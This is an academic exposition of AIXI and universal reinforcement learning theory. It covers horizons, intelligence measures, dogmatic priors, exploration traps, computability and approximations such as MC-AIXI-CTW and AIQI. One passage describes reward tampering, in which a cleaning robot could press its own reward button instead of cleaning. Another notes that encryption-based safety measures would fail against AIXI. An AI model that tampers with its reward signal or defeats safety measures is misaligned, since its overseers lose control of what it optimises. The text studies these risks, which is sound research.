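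Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, where the reward may come only at the end of the game. One alternative is to weight the reward in round $k$ by $1/k^2$, which makes the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter compares this to people, who at age $k$ usually don't plan much more than $k$ years ahead.

Removing the limit can lead to absurd behaviour. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for $n$ days in a row may then take $n^2$ days of holiday. It receives no reward for working and a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for 10 and resting for 100. An agent with a longer life should work longer first, and one with no final day always gains by working one more day, so it never takes a holiday and its total reward is zero.

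AIXI's definition seems to depend on two significant arbitrary choices, the horizon and the universal machine, though Hutter described the horizon as the only one.

### The universal intelligence measure

The measure in *Universal Intelligence* scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. This restriction keeps the values finite without a discount, so the measure doesn't depend on a choice of $\gamma$.

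AIXI gets the highest score because the value of a policy in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. We used this fact in the button example, where trying the right button was worth $m$ in world A and $0.5(m-1)$ in world B, and we averaged these values with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The measure $\Upsilon$ is the same kind of average over all the environments in $E$, so it equals the policy's value in the universal mixture, which AIXI maximises by definition. The argument requires the agent and the measure to use the same method of counting future rewards and, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, the same universal machine. If the machines differ, some other agent may score higher.

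AIXI can have the highest average and still lose to other agents in particular worlds. An agent that always presses the left button beats it in world B. *Universal Intelligence* gives a more dramatic example. A questioner repeatedly offers a player a $10 note and hands it over if the player says "Yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots them. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said "No" and lived. This world lowers the sensible player's score on the measure, but it has less weight than the simpler world in which "Yes" always pays $10.

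Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. Encoding the rules of chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with complexities of up to 100 bits determine almost the entire score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore score well while failing at most of the tasks people care about.

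### Reward is something the agent has to predict

In the AIXI equation, each reward $r_k$ is part of the percept $e_k$, so the programs have to predict it along with everything else. Each hypothesis therefore contains a rule for how reward arises as well as a model of the world. The agent isn't told this rule and has to learn it from experience. In Legg's coin game, for example, it has to learn that correct guesses earn reward. Worlds A and B differ only in the reward for pressing the right button.

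The same AIXI agent is suitable for any task that people can reward. *Universal Intelligence* compares rewarding the agent to training an animal. In a narrow sense, the animal's goal is always to get treats, but the trainer decides which tricks earn them. Hutter expected people to be part of the environment and to use the reward to dictate what is good and wrong.

AIXI learns about its environment only from its percepts. Suppose a cleaning robot receives reward when its operator presses a button, and the operator presses it exactly when the floor is clean. One program gives reward for clean floors and another gives it for button presses. Both fit the whole history, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. The problem of reward tampering arises once the robot can reach the button, because the two programs then imply different best actions.

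### What the definition takes for granted

The equation assumes unlimited computation in two ways. No algorithm can identify all the programs that fit the history, and even with a finite list of programs, the number of possible futures would be unmanageable. With only two actions and two percepts, there are about a million possible futures over ten rounds. Hutter had in mind an agent with actions and percepts the size of digital images and a life of about four billion rounds. Even that life would be far too short for every possible percept to occur.

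AIXI's definition also assumes that a reward arrives in every round and that maximising the total reward is the right goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the reward sum with a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history. The designers then have to write that function and decide what value to give a history that ends early.

Finally, AIXI treats itself as separate from its world. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is running their mind. Every maximum in the equation, up to round $m$, assumes that the agent will still be able to choose the best action. A program can represent the agent's destruction as an endless run of zero rewards, but not as a change to the way it chooses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI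 as a theoretical gold standard for single-agent reinforcement learning. The restriction to a single agent matters because AIXI can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI, since all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI itself is not.

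## In what sense is AIXI optimal, and what does exploration cost?

Whether AIXI is the best possible agent depends on the definition of "best". The literature contains at least four definitions, and AIXI meets only two of them when the class of possible environments contains every computable one.

| Kind of optimality | What it requires | Does AIXI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Best on average | No policy has a higher average value under the agent's own prior | Yes, by definition |
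| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Yes |
| Self-optimisation | In every environment, average reward approaches what an agent that knew the environment from the start would get | No, and no other agent does |
| Asymptotic optimality | In every environment, the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up | No |

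Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as optimal in the precise sense that it performs best on average across possible environments, weighted by its own prior. That average does not guarantee anything about how well AIXI performs in the environment it is actually in.

Self-optimisation would be such a guarantee. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent built like AIXI is self-optimising in any class of environments where some policy is self-optimising. The ergodic environments of textbook reinforcement learning form such a class, but the computable environments do not. In one computable world, pressing the left button first gives a reward of 1 for ever and pressing the right one first gives 0 for ever. In another, the buttons are swapped, so whichever button an agent presses first, it gets 0 for ever in one of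 the two worlds.

An agent can fail in this way and still be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts that researchers conjectured AIXI was asymptotically optimal until Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not. The key step in his proof was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

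### Why AIXI stops exploring

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that we can restate with two buttons. Pressing the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. Pressing the right button gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right button never working and 1/4 to it working from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting rounds. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round, and we scale values so that a reward of 1 in every round has value 1.

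Always pressing left is worth 0.5. Trying the right button once at the start, and going back to the left if it fails, is worth 0.5875, so the agent explores. But suppose that it tries the right button in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will ever work is now only 1/103. Another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the button starts working in round 1,000, the agent will go on collecting half of the available reward for ever.

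AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, and its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. It has no such guarantee for actions it doesn't take.

A possible trap makes exploration even less attractive. In the earlier example, where world A had a probability of 0.2, the agent never presses the right button if doing so in world B would end all reward, because $0.2m$ is less than $0.5m$ for every $m$. Its experience is then the same in both worlds, so it never gets evidence that could change its choice. It avoids the trap in world B but loses half of the available reward in world A.

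### A prior that forbids disobedience

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a suitable prior can use imaginary traps to tie AIXI to almost any policy. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press left", and the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. Then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and let the agent use the mixture

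$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a legitimate universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so their posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation will earn it no further reward, and it will stick to a policy worth 0.02 even if another would earn nearly 1.

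Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. The threat fails only if the agent values nothing beyond the current round's reward, since it then has no future reward to lose. In pure prediction, by contrast, a bad universal machine causes only a limited number of extra errors, because the predictor receives the same data whatever it does.

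Requiring the machine and some agreed reference machine to have short interpreters for each other would exclude dogmatic priors about complicated policies, but could let through a dogma as simple as "always press left". Leike and Hutter calculate that with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain descriptions of the policy $\pi$ and of $\varepsilon$, plus a fixed overhead, so a simple policy could keep it short.

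Their other bad prior is easier to exclude. It applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ rounds, and uses a machine on which every program begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all scramblings, every action leads to the same predictions, so every policy is optimal. This machine looks very artificial because it has no programs shorter than $m$ bits.

### Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

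Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival does better than policy $\pi$ in some environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it doesn't Pareto-dominate $\pi$. A program for this environment needs to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not.

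The universal intelligence measure's ranking of policies depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy scores close to the lowest possible score on the measure that uses the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, putting almost all the weight on a world in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every policy that starts differently scores close to 1. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine that gives it a score very close to the maximum.

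*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that this sensitivity might be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. On a machine that makes chess environments easy to program, for example, the measure would mainly test chess. Accepting this view means treating the measure as a family of tests and giving up the idea of a single most intelligent agent. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) instead looks for properties that a good machine should have, and proposes a symmetry between reward and punishment. Such a condition narrows the choice of machine, but many machines still satisfy it.

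### Agents that keep exploring

Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on a prior, and other agents can achieve it by exploring more than AIXI does. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best value still possible shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its life shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

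No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can satisfy the strong version under the usual kinds of discounting. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. To be optimal in the limit, the agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. But in another computable world, choosing "down" enough times in a row makes a reward of 1 available in every later round. The agent never finds out which world it is in, and in the second one its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

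For the weak version, Lattimore and Hutter built an agent for deterministic worlds that explores in bursts. In round $n$, it starts a burst of about $\log n$ random actions with probability $1/n$. Otherwise, it picks the first environment consistent with its history from a fixed list and follows the best policy for that environment. On this schedule, the agent should explore in only about a hundred of its first million rounds, though the bursts never stop and keep getting longer.

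The method needs a horizon that doesn't grow too fast. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as in the discounting that Hutter compared to human planning, the agent would have to explore for a fixed fraction of its life, and even weak asymptotic optimality is impossible. No deterministic computable policy can achieve weak asymptotic optimality either, because a program can predict the policy's action and reward only other actions.

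Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that draws an environment at random, with probability proportional to that environment's current weight. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps returning to it. The agent also keeps drawing false hypotheses that predict something better, and drops them when the predictions fail. In the example of the button that may start working later, this agent would keep trying the right button at longer and longer intervals. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero.

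Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward while exploring. In one example, a safe option always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 1,000 other options gives 1 while the rest give nothing. An agent that always takes the safe option forgoes a total reward of 10 over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling forgoes about 500, because it has to try about 500 options on average before it finds the best one.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomised agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided that its horizon stays bounded. Inq considers expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects to learn more. There is only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration rate falls to zero. Randomness lets Inq avoid the earlier impossibility result. A deterministic agent has to start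 a long exploration at some definite moment, and its value drops when it does. Inq decides afresh in every round whether to continue an expedition, so at any moment it is unlikely to complete a long one, and its expected reward stays close to the best possible. Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits itself for a whole horizon at a time.

Other designs have similar guarantees with different restrictions. Kim and Lee's model-free agent explores at a constant rate, so its value comes within any chosen margin of the best possible but does not converge to it. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality for agents that are optimistic about their environment, but only in finite or compact classes of environments.

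### Trying everything

If an agent can always recover from its mistakes, more exploration solves AIXI's problem at a tolerable loss of reward. Leike and colleagues prove that in such environments, with suitable discounting, an agent like theirs has an average loss per round that shrinks towards zero, compared with following the best policy from the start. No such bound is possible in environments with traps. Asymptotic optimality doesn't rule out falling into an inescapable trap, because an agent in one still does as well as it can from there. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that even an agent that destroys itself in the first round is asymptotically optimal.

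Cohen and colleagues then proved in 2020 that the exploration itself leads to disaster. They assume that near-maximal reward never lasts forever in the true environment, because an agent that had found such lasting reward could safely stop exploring. They also assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

Suppose that this agent only ever tries some sequence of actions, such as driving off a cliff, ten times, although it has endless opportunities. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that the eleventh try brings maximal reward for ever. This world is computable, and the agent's experience is the same in both worlds because it never makes an eleventh try. It therefore misses the maximal reward in the second world and isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite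 number of tries, so the agent must try the sequence infinitely often. The argument also covers every computable way of acting, for any number of rounds, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving a thousand tries, and no chance of surviving infinitely many. The theorem is therefore that any event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. Almost any real freedom of action includes some way to do oneself serious harm, so Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen.

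A slightly weaker theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous opportunity to recur in a fixed share of rounds. Cohen and colleagues add that the agents already in the literature try everything even without the assumption about paradise.

The theorems do not establish when the disaster will happen. In its first million rounds, Lattimore and Hutter's agent would start about 14 bursts of at most about 14 random actions each. Suppose it has two buttons and only one particular sequence of 14 presses is fatal. Only bursts that start late in this period are long enough to contain the sequence, so the chance that a burst produces it in the first million rounds is less than one in ten thousand. If a single wrong press is fatal, the agent will probably be dead after the first few bursts. Agents that explore to gain information may be at greater risk than those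 that explore randomly, because they seek out whatever they understand least. Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### The choice this leaves

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful and could never rule it out. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to jump. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable that AIXI gives up on exploring.

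But an agent that relies on its prior is only as safe as that prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that AIXI's prior may keep it out of traps or steer it into them. In the two-button example with a trap, an agent that gives world A a probability of 0.6 presses the right button immediately, since $0.6m$ is more than $0.5m$. Because it maximises expected reward, it takes this gamble even though it estimates a 40% chance of losing everything.

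Better background knowledge would help AIXI, which could learn to avoid cliffs from a description of them. It wouldn't protect an asymptotically optimal agent, because there is always some computable world that fits all the evidence against jumping but still rewards the next jump, and the agent's guarantee has to cover that world too.

An agent that explores enough to correct every error in its prior eventually falls into every accessible trap, while one that explores less is stuck with errors. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that an agent in a fully general environment can't guarantee its own safety and needs outside guidance. Their agent, like one that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves exploration to trusted mentors. The tradeoff is that both agents are guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor or better, rather than to eventually act as well as possible.

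## How close can computable agents come to AIXI?

No program can compute AIXI's actions, however long it runs. Versions of AIXI that limit the length and running time of the programs they consider are computable, but far too slow to use. Building a working agent therefore means replacing parts of AIXI's definition with something that takes less computation, and theorems that depended on those parts may no longer hold.

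### How incomputable is AIXI?

No computer can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but it can make guesses that end up right. It answers "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. If the program runs for ever, "no" was right, though we may never be sure of it. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to it. No such method works for some harder questions, such as whether a program stops on every possible input.

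Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent must be limit computable if it is to guide practical research. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but infinite-horizon AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not.

Ties between actions are one obstacle. If the estimated values of two actions stay close together, no finite amount of computing shows whether they are equal or differ very slightly, so the guess about which is better may never settle. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is always within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best.

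The other obstacle is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. It therefore favours an action that earns 0.01 and then nothing for ever over one that earns 1 just before the world ends. Requiring the future to be endless also makes the value harder to compute. Leike and Hutter remove both problems by counting each reward when it arrives. The resulting $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is limit computable even with an infinite horizon.

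This property is weak because there is no limit on how long the guesses take to settle. But nobody can improve it to full computability. Suppose some program always chose the same actions as AIXI. We could then write an environment that runs a copy of this program, gives no reward while the agent matches the copy, and gives a reward of 1 in every round after the first deviation. AIXI gives this environment some weight $w$, which never falls because the environment predicts every percept correctly. As AIXI keeps following the program, it learns to expect almost no reward from doing so, while deviating is worth at least $w$. It must therefore deviate eventually, which contradicts the assumption. Putnam's argument against computable predictors works in much the same way.

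Leike and Hutter also show that an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is computable if the agent knows its environment and the environment never ends. The incomputability therefore comes from learning over all programs. Planning is computable but very slow.

### AIXItl

Hutter designed a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only programs at most $l$ bits long that run for at most $t$ steps per round. He first considered applying these limits to the environments in the mixture and leaving AIXI's planning method unchanged. But the resulting agent would be guaranteed to do as well as other agents only if they also plan by searching every possible future. An agent that plans this way plays chess very badly if it has to move in a reasonable time.

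AIXItl therefore searches over complete agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. To rule out overestimates, Hutter requires a mathematical proof that the estimate never exceeds the program's true expected reward under the universal mixture. Before it starts to act, AIXItl checks every string up to a chosen length to see whether it is such a proof, and keeps the programs for which it finds one. In each round it runs all of these programs for $t$ steps, sets the estimate to zero for any that haven't finished, and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

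Each round takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. If the length limit $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ programs. If each runs for $t = 10^6$ steps, a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years for one round. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

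AIXItl keeps a form of optimality. In every round, its claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. But the theorem compares only claims, so good performance that can't be proved doesn't count. Another weakness, Hutter notes, is that the winning program may change from round to round, so each has to continue plans that another began. He compares this to taking over someone else's chess game. He expects AIXItl to behave like AIXI as all the limits grow, but only "in some sense".

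Bounded agents may also lack abilities that AIXI has by definition. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. AIXI can decrypt the message easily, because a program that tries every possible factor is short and AIXI ignores running time. A safety measure that relied on encryption would fail against AIXI but might work against a real system.

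### The Speed Prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior makes prediction computable by giving slow programs less weight. In one version, a program's weight is $2^{-\text{length}}$ divided by its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding a bit. The universal prior gives a 50-bit program that takes $2^{60}$ steps about a billion times more weight than an 80-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps, whereas the Speed Prior gives the faster program about a thousand times more weight. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests using this prior to scale AIXI down until it is computable.

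*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) proves that a version of the speed prior has a loss bound only a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's. The result applies when a program can compute the source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. The theorem doesn't cover sources that take longer to compute. By Putnam's argument, any computable predictor must fail on some computable sequences.

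The reduction in computation is also modest. Schmidhuber's original version takes exponential time. If the time doubles with each symbol, predicting a sequence of 100 symbols takes about $10^{30}$ steps. The version with the better bound can be computed in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time.

### An approximation that ran on a workstation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents the first version of AIXI that could learn and plan on an ordinary computer. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, after the two methods that replace AIXI's parts.

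Context tree weighting (CTW) replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over hypotheses that predict the next bit of the agent's history from a few of the most recent bits. Each hypothesis estimates the probability of a 1 as $(b+\frac12)/(a+b+1)$ after $a$ zeros and $b$ ones. Suppose the history so far is 0101010, and treat the first bit as given. A hypothesis that ignores the previous bit counts three ones and three zeros, so it gives 1 a probability of 1/2. A hypothesis that keeps separate counts for each previous bit gives 1 a probability of 0.875, because all three bits that followed a 0 were ones. The second hypothesis also gave the earlier bits a probability 20 times higher than the first did. If the two started with equal weights, their mixture now gives 1 a probability of about 0.86.

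A full hypothesis is a tree that specifies how many earlier bits to look at in each situation. There are 26 such trees if they may look back three bits and 458,330 if they may look back five. Veness and colleagues allowed between 32 and 96, so listing the trees is impossible. CTW instead stores the counts for each context $n$ and combines them by the rule

$$P_n = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n + \tfrac12\,P_{0n}\,P_{1n}$$

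Here $\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the probability given to the bits seen after context $n$, using only the counts for $n$, and $0n$ and $1n$ are the two contexts that extend $n$ one bit further back. The rule gives half the weight to stopping at $n$ and half to looking further back. It computes the mixture over all the trees exactly, with work per bit proportional to the maximum depth. Trees with shorter descriptions get more weight, as in the universal prior. Actions appear in the contexts, but the agent never predicts them, so it treats them as interventions, as AIXI does.

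Monte Carlo tree search replaces the calculation over all futures. Before each action, the agent uses its model to simulate possible futures, between 250 and 25,000 of them for the scores below. At points it has simulated before, it favours actions that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Beyond those points, it acts at random until the planning horizon. It then averages the total rewards of the simulations that began with each action and takes the action with the highest average. As the number of simulations grows, the result converges to that of the full search over the same horizon.

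In principle, the search can also work out when exploring is worthwhile, because the model learns within each simulated future. But it looked only 2 to 12 rounds ahead, too few for the agent to benefit from most of what it could learn by exploring. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions while the agent was learning, at a rate that started at 90% or more and then fell, and switched them off when measuring the final scores.

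| Task | Rounds of learning | Search time per action | Average reward per round | With one-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
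| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues report that these scores are optimal or nearly optimal, and the agent did at least as well as two rival algorithms on every task where they compared them. The last column comes from a simpler planner that compares only the first action and fills in the rest at random. It does almost as well on most tasks, so the tasks mainly test how well the agent learns a model. The exception is Extended Tiger, in which the seated player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, then has to stand up before opening the other door. The agent needed a great deal of experience, with half a million rounds to play tic-tac-toe well against an opponent who moved at random and five million for a poker game with three cards.

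The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues don't list a reward for catching a ghost, so any benefit from chasing them may have been indirect. The agent also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. This may be because it planned only four moves ahead and its model used only about the last 96 bits of history, which is less than four rounds at 26 bits each.

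This was an achievement for 2009, but Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. Its predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if the trees are deep enough and the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds, by a rule that never changes. To argue that average reward approaches the best possible, Veness and colleagues also assume that the world has no traps, so the agent can recover from every mistake. They admit that this argument is not completely rigorous.

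### Comparing universal agents in a gridworld

Aslanides and colleagues describe their 2017 experiments as the only non-trivial ones on AIXI besides those of Veness and colleagues, and as the only ones on its variants. Their accompanying software, *AIXIjs* (2017), implements the agents in JavaScript so that newcomers can experiment with them.

The agent moves around a small grid and senses only which adjacent tiles are walls. Each step gives a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gives −10. Some tiles dispense a reward of 100 with a fixed probability, but they look the same as empty tiles. The best plan is to find the dispenser with the highest probability and stay there. The agent must decide how long to search, and it needs several visits to tell whether a dispenser has a high probability or gave a reward by chance.

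The agents learn in the same way but explore differently. An AIXI-like agent maximises expected reward, while a Thompson sampling agent acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis for a whole horizon. Another agent acts on the simplest hypothesis that still fits the data reasonably well. Three "knowledge-seeking" agents ignore the reward. One values reducing its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and the other two value percepts they considered unlikely. In a world without randomness these goals lead to similar behaviour, because a percept can surprise the agent only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. The goals lead to different behaviour around a random dispenser, because its payouts remain unpredictable even after the agent has learned their probability.

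Such experiments illustrate how the agents behave early in life, which theorems about asymptotic optimality leave open.

### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids searching through future plans by predicting its own behaviour. Like AIXI, it has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, but it also has a mixture $\zeta$ over policies. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will ultimately follow.

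The result depends on the self-model. In the earlier two-button example with ten rounds left, there is a 0.2 probability that the right button always pays 1, and otherwise it never pays. AIXI tries the right button because that is worth 5.6, while always pressing left is worth 5. But if Self-AIXI predicts that it will press left in all later rounds whatever happens, trying the right button is worth only $0.2 + 9 \times 0.5 = 4.7$, so it presses left, which confirms its prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to learn about its world.

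Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* identifies as crucial the assumption that the agent's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$. This "grain of truth" condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on $\zeta$. The known solutions use idealised devices such as reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Kim and Lee consider some of the other assumptions unjustified and replace them with random exploration at a fixed rate. They prove that the agent's value eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible, where the margin depends on the exploration rate.

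### Learning without a world model

Kim and Lee's model-free agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward after each action using a mixture of predictors trained on its past actions and the rewards that followed. The total for a recent action isn't known until several rounds later, so the agent keeps a set of predictors that take turns, each learning only from complete totals. AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because the reward it predicts depends on how it will behave.

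The theorem that AIQI eventually comes close to the best possible value assumes that AIQI learns from its own behaviour, and the result can fail when it learns from someone else's. In a simple case of Kim and Lee's counterexample, each game lasts two rounds. Pressing button 1 twice gives a reward of 1, pressing button 1 and then another button gives 0, and starting with any other button gives 0.3. Suppose the agent learns from a player who, after starting with button 1, presses it again only 15% of the time. It learns that starting with button 1 gives an average reward of 0.15, so it prefers to start with another button. An agent that learned the rules of the game, as AIXI does, would press button 1 twice. This weakness could matter for safety proposals in which a mentor chooses many of the actions.

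Kim and Lee compared computable versions of AIQI and AIXI, both using CTW, on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. AIQI did better for the same computing time because it doesn't simulate futures. They gave the AIXI version fewer simulations than Veness and colleagues had. They acknowledge that it can reach optimal performance with far more computation. The AIQI version they tested omits the delay between updates used in their proof, so its good scores don't confirm the theorem.

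The theorem also doesn't make AIQI safe. In the experiments, the agent kept choosing at least 1% of its actions at random. If such an agent must press one of two buttons each round and one is fatal, its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is below 1%. As with other asymptotic guarantees, the theorem still holds for an agent that has destroyed itself.

### When performance survives and safety does not

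The same problem affects the limit-computable version of AIXI, even without random exploration. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 in every round, with a discount of 0.99 and values scaled so that the maximum is 1. Another policy earns the same but has a 1 in 10,000 chance in each round of falling into a trap that ends all reward. Its value is about 0.990, so it is $\varepsilon$-optimal for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But its chance of avoiding the trap for 100,000 rounds is less than 1 in 20,000. An approximation can therefore be within 1% of the best value at every moment and still be almost certain to fall into such a trap eventually.

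Leike and Hutter note that $\varepsilon$ can shrink over time, which reduces the permitted risk. But if it shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, the small risks can still add up to certain disaster. Shrinking it in proportion to $1/t^2$ leaves some chance of avoiding the trap forever.

Average performance also hides gaps in what an agent can represent. The Pacman agent couldn't have learned that a warning seen ten rounds earlier made some action fatal, because the warning would no longer be in its memory. If such warnings are rare, the gap hardly affects the average score. In Pacman a fatal mistake would do little harm anyway, since the game restarts when a ghost catches the player. Planning can make rare errors worse. A model may be wrong about only one plan in 1,000, but if the error makes a fatal plan look like the best available, the planner will choose it.

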